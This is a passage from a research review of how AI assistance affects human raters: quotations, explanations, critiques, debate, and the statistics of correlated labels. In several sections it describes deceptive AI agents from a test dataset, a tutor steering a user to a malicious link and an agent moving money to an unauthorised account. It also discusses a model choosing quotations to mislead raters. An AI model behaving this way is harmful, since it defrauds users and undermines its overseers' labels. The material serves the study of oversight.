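The quotations may not account for all of the last two points, because the two sets of raters also differed in experience. The unassisted labels came from the first wave of the study, while the new group with quotations was open to anyone from the earlier waves. In the fairer comparison, between separate groups working at about the same time, quotations gave individual raters a 6-point advantage on the hard sentences, which is about 0.9 points over the whole set.

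Raters in a later wave came from the same pool but had more practice by then, from these experiments and from other teams' fact-checking tasks. Without assistance, they labeled 74.1% of the hard sentences correctly, slightly more than the earlier group had with quotations. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the model's full output, with its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. With routing, overall accuracy was 90.3% using unassisted labels, 90.5% using labels from raters with quotations, and 88.9% using labels from raters who saw the full output.

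The simplest explanation is that raters had learned to find for themselves what the assistant used to find for them. Alternatively, weaker raters may have dropped out. People could also take part in several conditions, so some "unassisted" raters had probably seen the assistant's searches and quotations in other sessions and learned from them. If so, the assistant contributed to their improvement.

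Whatever the cause, experience changes which label to prefer when raters disagree. Suppose two raters disagree on 30% of the hard sentences. If both are new to the task and only one has quotations, that rater will be right in about 60% of the disagreements. If both are practised and only one has seen the full output, the unassisted rater will be right in about 57%. A new rater with quotations (73.3% accurate) and a practised rater without help (74.1%) are so close that there is almost no reason to prefer either.

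### Reading the explanation instead of the evidence

An AI's written explanation could do harm if raters read it instead of the evidence it summarises. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people review eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could open with a click. Of the people who got no written explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55 to 57% of those who got one.

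Yet the explanations didn't make people significantly more likely to accept a wrong verdict. People accepted 36% of wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict, and 32% with an explanation of the model's uncertainty. This may be partly because the alternative to accepting the verdict was to ask for more research, so people could be cautious without working out the answer. Every group saw the verdict, so the experiment didn't measure how people would have done with the documents alone.

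In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a clearer drawback to showing people a model's explanation. People checked details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, and about 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a model's explanation of the answer. People with the paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the full article, and faster. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more of the details and missed more of the errors.

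Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, so their experiment tests one-sided explanations. More balanced ones might do less harm. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared conventional explanations with "evaluative" help, which sets out the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. When the AI was wrong, people reporting illegal online content chose the right legal provision more often with evaluative help.

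Extracts have a weakness too, because whatever selects them can leave out something important. An assistant could quote the log entry for a second backup and omit a later line showing that the copy had failed. Irons and colleagues found preliminary signs that the full article was safer for complicated answers. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the quotations didn't mislead people much even when the model's verdict was wrong, but the model had no incentive to deceive anyone. A model with an incentive to get a particular label could select quotations that lead raters to it.

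People sometimes do better when they see the model's reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, people with explanations were the most likely both to accept correct AI predictions and to recover from wrong ones. A reader can check each step of an explanation against the text of a logic question, whereas checking a summary of web pages means reading the pages. This suggests showing raters whatever they can check on the spot, which will sometimes include reasoning.

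### Two candidate answers

Xu and colleagues tested two other kinds of help on a wider range of tasks, from graduate-level science questions to spotting deceptive AI agents. They chose the items in each dataset on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, 191 in all, and reported results for 122 of them.

One group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This help raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they could only partly tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

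The help made much less difference when a developer already had three labels per item. Majority votes were right 35.2% of the time without help and 38.5% with it. Voting was about 7 points more accurate than individual raters when they worked without help, and barely more accurate when they had it.

Xu and colleagues read through the items and found that suggestions helped most when they made checking easier. A suggestion could narrow a long story down to one hypothesis, or be nearly right and easy to correct. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on tedious tasks, where a careful person working alone could find the answer but a tired one might just accept the suggestion.

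Showing raters a second candidate answer did little to protect them from a wrong first one. On some of the tasks, people seemed to settle on the first answer even when the second was right. The order of the answers can't be the whole explanation, because Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates. On a deception dataset, when the model's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. The model may have written a more convincing explanation for its top answer.

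### Why splitting the task failed on deception

The other method was an earlier version of the subtask delegation that Shi and colleagues used. GPT-5-mini split each item into about nine smaller questions, left about a fifth of them to the rater, and combined all the answers into a final one.

This approach worked well for questions that needed several web searches. On 20 of them, the majority answer was right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for unassisted people and 30% for the model alone. Each search was a separate task, and a person could do the ones the model had low confidence in.

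The method got all 17 items about deceptive AI behaviour wrong, while majority votes of unassisted raters got nine right. GPT-5-mini got 14 right when it only had to say whether the behaviour was suspicious, so the model was capable of the task and the failure came from how the method divided the work.

In one conversation, an AI tutor helped a user with gardening while secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten questions about topics such as removing weeds and keeping cats away. In another item, an agent moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 questions about topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all itself, and left none for the rater. Neither list included a question about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

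Xu and colleagues propose a better prompt that could restore that question. But deception may be harder to divide into parts than a web search for a more basic reason. The agent could give sound gardening advice and get every spreadsheet column right while still working against its user, so someone has to look at the whole sequence and judge its purpose.

The method also makes assisted labels harder to distinguish from model labels. On questions about long stories, GPT-5-mini left only 0.5% of the smaller questions to people. Majority accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, matching the model's own accuracy on those 16 items. Because the model also wrote the final answers, a dataset that listed them as assisted human judgments would contain something close to the model's own output.

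### What to record about each assisted label

The tag "assisted" could cover a rater who read three quotations, one who saw only a verdict, and one who approved a nearly finished answer. A developer therefore needs to record exactly what each rater saw, including the wording, and preferably which sources the rater opened. In the study by Warren and colleagues, nearly half of the people who got explanations left at least one document unopened, and a developer could not identify them from their final answers alone.

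The record should also show when the help appeared and what the rater had answered before that. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos without help, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, including some deliberately wrong scores, and could revise their own. Because the researchers kept the first scores, they could calculate an expert consensus that the AI had not influenced.

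Missing records can distort comparisons between assisted and unassisted raters. Shi and colleagues had some older ratings with no note of whether the rater had help, and their system counted these as unassisted by default. On one set of search questions, this gave the unassisted committees about seven ratings per item and the assisted committees about three. Larger committees are usually more accurate, and the mistake reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers removed the old ratings. The record should therefore also include the number of raters behind each committee label.

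The assistant's verdict and confidence are worth recording even if the rater never saw them. Without the verdict, a developer can't tell whether a label agrees with the assistant or corrects it, and the value of a label depended heavily on that in the study by Jain and colleagues. Confidence helps identify the items on which people are likely to do better than the assistant, at least when it tracks accuracy as well as it did in that study. The assistant's version is also worth recording, because a new version will make different mistakes.

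Finally, the developer should record how many similar items the rater had already judged, and with what help, because no one can tell from the label alone whether the rater was new or practised.

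## When a model's critique improves a human judgment

Unlike a bare verdict, a critique gives the rater a particular fault to check, such as a wrong date in a reply about the smallpox vaccine. But a critique is one-sided, because it lists faults and leaves out merits. Whether it improves the label depends on whether the fault is real and matters to the verdict, whether the rater can check it, and what the critique leaves out.

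### What makes a critique good

Scientific peer review provides some of the best data on whether AI criticisms are correct and important. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and three AI systems. The best human reviewer of each paper was correct 92% of the time, compared with 82 to 86% for the AI systems. Among correct criticisms, the scientists rated those from the AI systems as more important, at an average of 1.53 to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.39 for the best human reviewer. The AI systems could list at most five criticisms per paper while the humans had no limit, which may have kept some trivial points off the AI lists.

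A criticism's importance seems harder to judge than its correctness. A rater can be sure that a criticism is correct without knowing how much it should count. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time but on its importance only 60% of the time. Part of that gap arises because importance had three levels and correctness had two.

A true and important criticism doesn't help a rater who can't check it. Anyone can look up when Edward Jenner tested the vaccine, but a rater may have to read hundreds of pages to check a critique saying that an agent's log shows a failed backup. The scientists found that about 90 to 97% of the AI systems' correct criticisms had enough evidence, but they were experts in the field, and the same evidence might mean little to an ordinary rater.

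Omissions are the hardest problem to notice from the critique itself. The three AI systems together commented on the same parts of a paper as the human reviewers 83% of the time, but made the same criticism only 46% of the time. Someone who read only the AI reviews would have missed about half of the human reviewers' criticisms.

### How a true criticism can mislead

Suppose a critique of the plain vaccine reply makes the correct but minor point that it never explains where the word "vaccine" comes from. The fluent reply gives the wrong date for Jenner's test, but the rater hasn't noticed and the critique covers only the plain reply. The rater now knows of one fault in the plain reply and none in the fluent one, so they prefer the fluent one.

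To put this more exactly, let q_A and q_B be the rater's first impressions of replies A and B, and let c_A and c_B be how much each reply's unnoticed faults should lower those impressions. Reply A deserves to win if

q_A − c_A > q_B − c_B.

A critique of A alone reveals c_A and leaves the rater treating c_B as zero.

A critique that covers only one of two replies can make raters much less accurate. Suppose replies A and B are equal except that A has a minor fault and B a serious one. Unassisted raters notice each fault 30% of the time, independently. They prefer the reply whose known faults are less serious, and guess if they have noticed none, so they correctly choose A 54.5% of the time. If a critique tells them about A's minor fault, they will choose A only when they notice B's serious one. Their accuracy then falls to 30%, even though the average number of faults they know about rises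 from 0.6 to 1.3 per pair. If critiques of both replies instead raised the chance of noticing each fault to 80%, accuracy would be 82%.

### Early experiments with summaries

Most early research on critiques counted the faults people found. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries of stories and articles. They asked people to write as many different criticisms of a summary as they could. Assisted people also saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt or edit. The model had written some of the summaries, and people had written the rest, either honestly or with a deliberately hidden flaw.

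Assisted annotators found about 50% more faults. In the misleading summaries, they found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted annotators. The writers of those summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, and 73% of the unassisted ones. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that mistaken ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

The critiques also lowered people's overall ratings of the model's summaries, from an average of 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The lower ratings weren't necessarily more accurate, since minor faults accounted for the largest increase in criticisms. In one randomly chosen sample, all five of the model's distinct criticisms of a summary concerned the misspelling "principals".

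Saunders and colleagues had first tested critiques on choosing the better of two answers, the task that matters most for preference labels. They treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as correct and tested whether critiques brought a single rater closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, but the model's critiques produced only small improvements that could have been noise. The researchers stopped because detecting the effects took too much labelling.

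That standard was unfair to the critiques, though. If a critique revealed a flaw that most of the five people had missed, a rater who responded to it sensibly would be marked wrong. So the result is only weak evidence that the model's critiques didn't help people choose. Still, the best-known early success in finding flaws came without a demonstrated improvement in preference labels.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

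Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, described CriticGPT, the OpenAI model that found the "/safedir" bug. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors then rated competing critiques of the altered code, partly on whether they mentioned the inserted bug. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

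The researchers tested CriticGPT on new inserted bugs and on natural ones, which were mistakes by ChatGPT that a rater had already caught. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Contractors who didn't know the source of the critiques preferred the models' to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs. Because people had found all the natural bugs without CriticGPT, the test can't show how well it finds the natural bugs that people miss, which are the main reason for having a critic.

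Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. On natural bugs, they wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, though no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, but more than unassisted contractors did.

Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing among them with a larger or smaller bonus for length. They didn't know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have required a separate round of labelling and training. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but acknowledged that a critic might also introduce consistent new biases.

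How likely a flaw must be before a critic reports it depends on what the critique is for. If missing a bug is four times as bad as investigating a false alarm, the critic should report anything with more than a 20% chance of being real. That threshold may suit a programmer looking for security holes. For a preference label, believing in an invented flaw can do as much harm as missing a real one, because either mistake can reverse the label. If raters accept whatever they read, the critic should then report only flaws that are more likely real than not, though raters who check carefully can use less certain criticisms.

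A better procedure can also reduce both missed problems and unsupported criticisms. In *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an AI reviewer of scientific papers about three times as much computation to search for problems. The share of papers with a missed major problem fell only from 14.4% to 13.7%, while the share with an unsupported major criticism rose from 15.5% to 17.3%. When they used about the same amount of computation to check the existing criticisms against the paper before searching for more, missed problems fell to 12.5% and unsupported criticisms to 8.1%. Language models graded the reviews, so human graders might have reached different figures.

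McAleese and colleagues also came close to comparing assisted with unassisted labels. They ran CriticGPT on mostly non-code replies from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor read the critique and reviewed the reply. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" replies similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

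CriticGPT probably found real problems that the first raters had missed. But it chose which replies to flag, so the 24% and the 6% describe different sets of replies. No independent judge established which ratings were right. In the other 76% of the cases it flagged, the contractors found no problem that serious, so a flag from CriticGPT would have been a poor reason to change a label unless a person agreed with it.

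### Where a critique directs attention

A critique can also lead people to miss flaws they would have found alone. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed short programs containing deliberately inserted problems. They reviewed some programs alone, some starting from a review by GPT-4, and some starting from a list of every inserted problem, which the researchers presented as AI-generated.

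GPT-4's reviews mentioned 42% of the inserted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers working alone. If they had added GPT-4's findings to what they would normally find, and the two overlapped only by chance, they would have reported about 71%. Either GPT-4 found almost nothing that they would have missed, or they searched less because they had its review. Tufano and colleagues favour the second explanation, and the developers' comments did cluster on the lines that GPT-4 had flagged. Developers with the reviews reported more problems in total, 11.8 per program compared with 7.7, but the increase came from less serious ones.

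Developers who started from the complete list of inserted problems usually reported all of them. The benefit of a critique therefore depended heavily on what it left out, and GPT-4 missed some serious bugs, including a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of base 16. Current models would presumably miss much less, but the danger remains wherever people stop searching once they have a critique. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has submitted their own.

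More recent studies of code review mostly measure whether developers act on comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that developers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) reports that 60% of valid human comments led to changes, compared with 0.9 to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. Short comments attached to particular lines were more likely to lead to changes.

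These rates seem to contradict Tufano and colleagues, who found that developers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 reported. The difference may be due to effort, since developers in the experiment could keep a comment by leaving it in place, while those in real projects had to change their code. Labelling is more like the experiment, because a rater can accept a critique with a click. Low adoption in software projects is therefore weak evidence that raters will be equally selective.

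In interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), some developers say that AI review improves their attention because they can leave low-level problems to it and concentrate on larger questions such as design. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a company trial in which developers generally preferred to see the AI review first rather than ask for help when they wanted it, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Neither study shows that developers found more of the serious problems, and Tufano and colleagues warn about seeing the AI review first.

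A small peer-review trial shows how a shared critique might narrow people's judgments. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) chose a paper that its original reviewers had rated 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. Four new people read the same detailed ChatGPT critique, which included no rating, and could also consult the paper. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique may have anchored them, and note that a detailed critique can influence which issues people attend to. The trial is only an illustration because it used one paper and different people in each group, and the narrower range could also be chance.

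ChatGPT gave the paper an 8 when asked to rate it based on the same critique. Its disagreement with the four people was therefore about how much the listed strengths and weaknesses should count, which can't be determined from a list. Wang and colleagues propose a separate check for this, decision proportionality, to assess whether a problem justifies its influence on the decision.

### Debate as paired critique

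Debate addresses the one-sidedness of a critique by having two AI systems defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments. A judge then decides between the answers. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question the system.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 judges assessed statements about Covid-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They answered once alone and again after three rounds in which they could question the AI systems. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a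 wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptical judges also did better after debate (69.0%) than after consultancy (64.3%), but that difference could be due to chance.

The comparison with debate is harsh on consultancy, because the consultant argued for the truth only about half the time. In the published counts, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it didn't. If judges responded the same way to an adviser that was right 80% of the time, their accuracy would rise by about 13 points, nearly twice the gain from debate. A single adviser would help more than debate if it was right more than about two-thirds of the time. The case for debate is therefore strongest when a developer doesn't know how reliable the assistant is, or suspects that it has a reason to mislead.

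Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single consultant. About half of the judges had started with a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain the low starting point. Even after the debate, their accuracy was only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

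Earlier experiments suggest that debate helps when the debaters have information the judge lacks. Several used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, short debates without full access to information didn't improve accuracy, but Michael and colleagues (2023) found debate better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that in this arrangement debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. When the judge has the same information as the debaters, debate has not consistently beaten letting the judge answer directly.

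Debate has helped most clearly when the debaters had relevant knowledge that the judge lacked. Rahman and colleagues' debaters also had reference sources to cite. In the studies by Jain and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues, arguments for both sides did not significantly raise overall accuracy, so the format alone is not enough.

For preference labels, a developer could have one assistant criticise the fluent vaccine reply and another criticise the plain one. A minor fault in one reply would then be less likely to decide the label just because nobody had looked for faults in the other. The rater still has to decide how serious each fault is, because an assistant told to criticise a good reply will find something to say, and a rater who counts objections might judge the replies equally bad.

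### Does the rater who saw the flaw win?

When an assisted and an unassisted label conflict, a natural argument for the assisted one is:

- P1: The assisted rater saw a flaw that the unassisted rater missed.
- P2: A rater who has seen more of the flaws judges better.
- Conclusion: The assisted label should prevail.

P2 doesn't always hold, as the example with one minor and one serious fault shows. P1 can also fail, because the unassisted rater may have noticed the flaw and thought it unimportant. A label alone doesn't distinguish these cases, though a written reason might.

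The argument works if we also require that the flaw is real and outweighs both the reply's merits and the flaws in the alternative. In the earlier notation, if the unassisted rater prefers A, the assisted rater is right to switch to B when c_A − c_B is greater than q_A − q_B.

If one reply in five contains a factual error, and the critic reports an error in 90% of those replies and 15% of the others, then a reply it flags has a 60% chance of containing one. For the fluent vaccine reply with the false date, looking up Jenner's test raises that chance close to certainty within a minute. The unassisted raters' silence is hardly evidence against the flaw, since few people know the date.

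The flaw must also be serious enough to change the rater's choice. Suppose the rater would otherwise score the fluent reply 7 and the plain one 5. The user asked about the vaccine's origin, so the rater might reasonably deduct 3 points for a date that is wrong by 27 years and prefer the plain reply, 5 to 4. If the user had asked how vaccination protects people and the reply mentioned the date in passing, the rater might deduct only 1 point and should still prefer the fluent reply.

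Finally, someone has to examine the plain reply with similar care. If it described Jenner injecting the boy with smallpox instead of cowpox in that first test, the error might lower its score by 2 points or more, which would put the fluent reply ahead again. In the original example the plain reply has no errors, so the assisted label is right, but a rater who has read only a critique of the fluent reply doesn't yet know that.

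This comparison is unnecessary if the developer only wants to know whether the fluent reply contains a false statement. The wrong date is a false statement regardless of what the plain reply contains.

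## Why agreement among assisted raters counts for less

Suppose five raters read the same AI summary of an agent's log and label the agent's plan safe, while three raters who never saw the summary label it unsafe. A majority vote would label the plan safe. But if the summary gets a detail wrong, such as whether the backups have a second copy, the error can mislead all five raters who read it. Their labels are therefore weaker evidence than labels from five raters who each read the log separately.

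### One suggestion, five votes

In the tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 tagged each excerpt once, and all five assisted raters saw the same tags. The rise in full agreement mentioned earlier, from 8% to 38%, refers to the share of GPT-4's tags that all five raters chose. The share that at least four raters chose was 24% without suggestions and 56 to 65% with them, depending on how the suggestions appeared.

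Schroeder and colleagues point out that giving everyone the same suggestions itself raises agreement. The extra agreement on each excerpt came from a single GPT-4 answer, no matter how many people approved it.

### Five assisted raters against three unassisted

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and a model is right 80% of the time. Each of five assisted raters copies the model with probability 0.7 and otherwise judges alone, with 70% accuracy. Each assisted rater is then right 77% of the time.

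When the model is right, each assisted rater is right with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. When the model is wrong, the figure is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The chances of a unanimous verdict are therefore

- all five right: 0.8 × 0.91⁵ + 0.2 × 0.21⁵ ≈ 0.499
- all five wrong: 0.2 × 0.79⁵ + 0.8 × 0.09⁵ ≈ 0.062.

Dividing the first number by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 8. If the odds start even, a unanimous verdict is right about eight times as often as it is wrong. A developer who treated the five raters as independent, each with 77% accuracy, would calculate a ratio of (0.77/0.23)⁵, or about 420.

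The model's answer alone gives odds of 4 to 1. Each rater who agrees with the model multiplies those odds by 0.91/0.79, or about 1.15, so the five people together only double them. An independent unassisted rater with 70% accuracy multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33.

If three such unassisted raters all disagree with the five, their likelihood ratio is 2.33³, or about 12.7. The odds are then 12.7 to 8.1 in their favour, so their label is right 61% of the time and should prevail. It would take nine unanimous assisted raters to outweigh them. Yet when one assisted rater disagrees with one unassisted rater, the assisted rater would be right 59% of the time.

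Dissent within the assisted group is much more informative than agreement. In this example, a rater who contradicts the model must have judged alone. If four of the five agree with the model and one doesn't, the odds for the model's answer fall from about 8:1 to 3:1.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as these variations show:

| | Likelihood ratio, five assisted | Likelihood ratio, three unassisted | Chance that the three are right |
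|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8.1 | 12.7 | 61% |
| Assisted raters wrongly treated as independent | 420 | 12.7 | 3% |
| Assisted raters copy with probability 0.9 | 4.9 | 12.7 | 72% |
| Model right 90% of the time | 18.2 | 12.7 | 41% |
| Unassisted errors correlated at 0.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 46% |

The conclusion reverses if the model is right more than about 86% of the time, or if the unassisted raters' errors are slightly correlated. Suppose the three unassisted raters follow the same hunch on one item in ten, that hunch is right 70% of the time, and they judge the other items independently. Their likelihood ratio then falls from 12.7 to 7.0, slightly below that of the five assisted raters.

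Unassisted raters can easily share a hunch. Most people don't know when Edward Jenner tested the smallpox vaccine, and most are impressed by fluent writing. If three unassisted raters all prefer a fluent reply with the wrong date, their agreement shows little more than a shared gap in their knowledge.

### What voting and Dawid–Skene do with copied labels

The usual argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Later versions of the theorem add an opinion leader whom the other voters sometimes copy, as assisted annotators sometimes copy the AI.

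With the numbers above, a majority of five assisted raters is right 80.8% of the time. Adding raters doesn't help, because a large group almost always follows the model, so its accuracy approaches the model's 80%. Five independent unassisted raters reach 83.7% and nine reach 90%, even though each is less accurate than an assisted rater. A large assisted group could outvote the model's mistakes only if its members copied the model less than about 29% of the time, because more than half would then be right when the model was wrong.

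The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement among labels, overstates the evidence even more than voting does. In the example, two assisted raters give the same label on 80% of items. Raters with unrelated mistakes would have to be about 89% accurate to agree that often, so the method would estimate the assisted raters' accuracy at roughly 89%, which is actually how often they match the model. Their real accuracy is 77%. The method would then put the odds that a unanimous verdict is correct at roughly 30,000 to 1, when the true odds are 8 to 1. If the data also included the three unassisted raters, the method would estimate their accuracy largely from their agreement with the assisted group and put it at about 63% instead of 70%.

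A developer can fix the method by treating the assistant as a separate source. The method then estimates the chance that a rater gives label l given both the true label k and the assistant's answer m, rather than given k alone. This requires a record of the assistant's answers and some reference or unassisted labels. With assisted labels alone, the developer can't tell whether raters agreed with the assistant because it was right or because they copied it.

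### How strongly errors overlap in practice

Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between different sources in which items they got right. A correlation of 1 means that two sources are right on exactly the same items, and 0 means that knowing one source's mistakes doesn't help predict the other's. The correlation was 0.41 between unassisted committees and the models, and 0.60 between the two models, Sonnet and Gemini.

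Unassisted people give a better second opinion on a model than their accuracy suggests. On seven of the eight datasets, unassisted committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate overall. Choosing perfectly between the two models' labels would give 74.9% accuracy on the test items. Choosing perfectly between the labels of unassisted people and either model would give 78.1 to 79.1%.

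Assistance seems to remove much of this advantage. The accuracies that Shi and colleagues report for all items imply that the committees' correlation with Sonnet rose from about 0.39 without help to 0.62 when they chose from its candidate answers. Their correlation with Gemini rose from about 0.41 to 0.68 when Gemini split the task into smaller questions. An assisted committee therefore correlated with its assistant about as strongly as a second model would.

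Part of that rise is harmless, because the correlation goes up when raters learn a right answer from an assistant on an item the model also gets right. But the committees also corrected far fewer of the models' errors when they had help, which is harmful. The comparison has the weaknesses described earlier, including groups that may have differed in skill.

Even labels from people who never saw the model's answer aren't fully independent of it, since some items are hard for everyone. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the effect. Let C be the amount by which the share of items that both sources get wrong exceeds what unrelated errors would produce. Then

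P(human right, model wrong) = P(human right) × P(model wrong) − C,

and the share of items where only the model is right shrinks by the same C.

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and a model is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are unrelated, the odds that an answer they agree on is correct are 9.3 to 1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.41, the covariance C is about 0.075 and the odds fall to 4.7 to 1, only slightly better than the 4 to 1 odds for the model alone. They also disagree less often, on 23% of items instead of 38%, but the model is right in 72% of those disagreements instead of 63%. So a developer who assumes independence will give too much weight to both the person's agreement and the person's objections.

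### Overcounting without careless raters

The problem arises even when every rater uses the assistant sensibly instead of copying it. Suppose five pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells in an image. Their own estimates average 42%, and an AI system predicts 60%. If the AI and each pathologist are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, each pathologist should move halfway towards the AI, and their final estimates will average 51%.

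But the six estimates are equally good, and weighting them equally gives 45%. Averaging the final estimates gives the AI half the weight instead of a sixth, even though each pathologist individually did the right thing.

This is the shared-information problem, which Palley and Soll (2019) address in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*. They propose also asking people what they expect the others to say on average. People who know that everyone has seen the same prediction will expect the others to lean towards it. In the example, pathologists who reason this way would expect their colleagues to average 55.5%, which is 4.5 points above the actual average of 51%. The developer therefore moves the average down 4.5 points to 46.5%, close to the ideal 45%. The correction depends on raters knowing roughly what their colleagues saw and thinking sensibly about how they would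 respond.

### Collecting the judgments separately

A more direct solution is to ask people and the model for separate judgments and let a formula combine them. A developer with reference labels for a sample of items can fit

log-odds of the answer = β₀ + β_H × (human's report) + β_M × (model's report).

If the two reports share much of their information, the fitted weights β_H and β_M are smaller, so the formula doesn't count the shared information twice.

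Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this idea on the 227 radiologists whose readings Martin analysed. They measured performance by the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with a condition is rated higher than one without it. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula of this kind that combined the AI's predictions with radiologists' unaided reports scored 0.88. Showing the radiologists the predictions moved their estimates towards the AI's but did not improve their average performance.

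Agarwal and colleagues trace this failure to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A developer makes the second mistake across several raters when counting five assisted labels as five independent judgments. Because the radiologists assumed independence, the AI's prediction sometimes moved their estimates in the wrong direction. AI assistance improved the estimates when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and made them worse when its prediction was uncertain.

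They conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, also wrote a 2025 editorial with the physician Eric Topol arguing for clearly separate roles for radiologists and AI, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

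Labelling projects may gain less from the formula than radiology did. The radiologists whose reports it used had seen the patients' clinical histories, which the AI had not. A rater who reads the same two replies as the model may add little beyond general knowledge and judgment.

The fact-checking study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, is closer to labelling. Online participants classified statements as true or false and could search the web, and GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true. In the study's second stage, the approaches compared as follows:

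| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI | about 73.3% |
| The AI where it is confident, and people without its probability elsewhere | 74.7% |
| The AI where it is confident, and people with its probability elsewhere | 74.9% |

A formula that combined people's reports with the AI's probabilities, using data from both stages, reached 75.3%, only 0.4 points better than the best approach in the table. The participants had seen the AI's probability before giving those reports, so the result shows that a formula can use assisted judgments better than people do, but it doesn't test collecting people's judgments separately from the AI's. Comparing the last two rows, where the AI handles the cases it is confident about and people judge the rest, is a fairer test. Showing people the AI's probability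 on the cases they judged added 0.2 points, which could be chance.

Showing people the AI's probability added about 3.5 points when they had to decide every case, but almost nothing when the developer could let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the rest to people.

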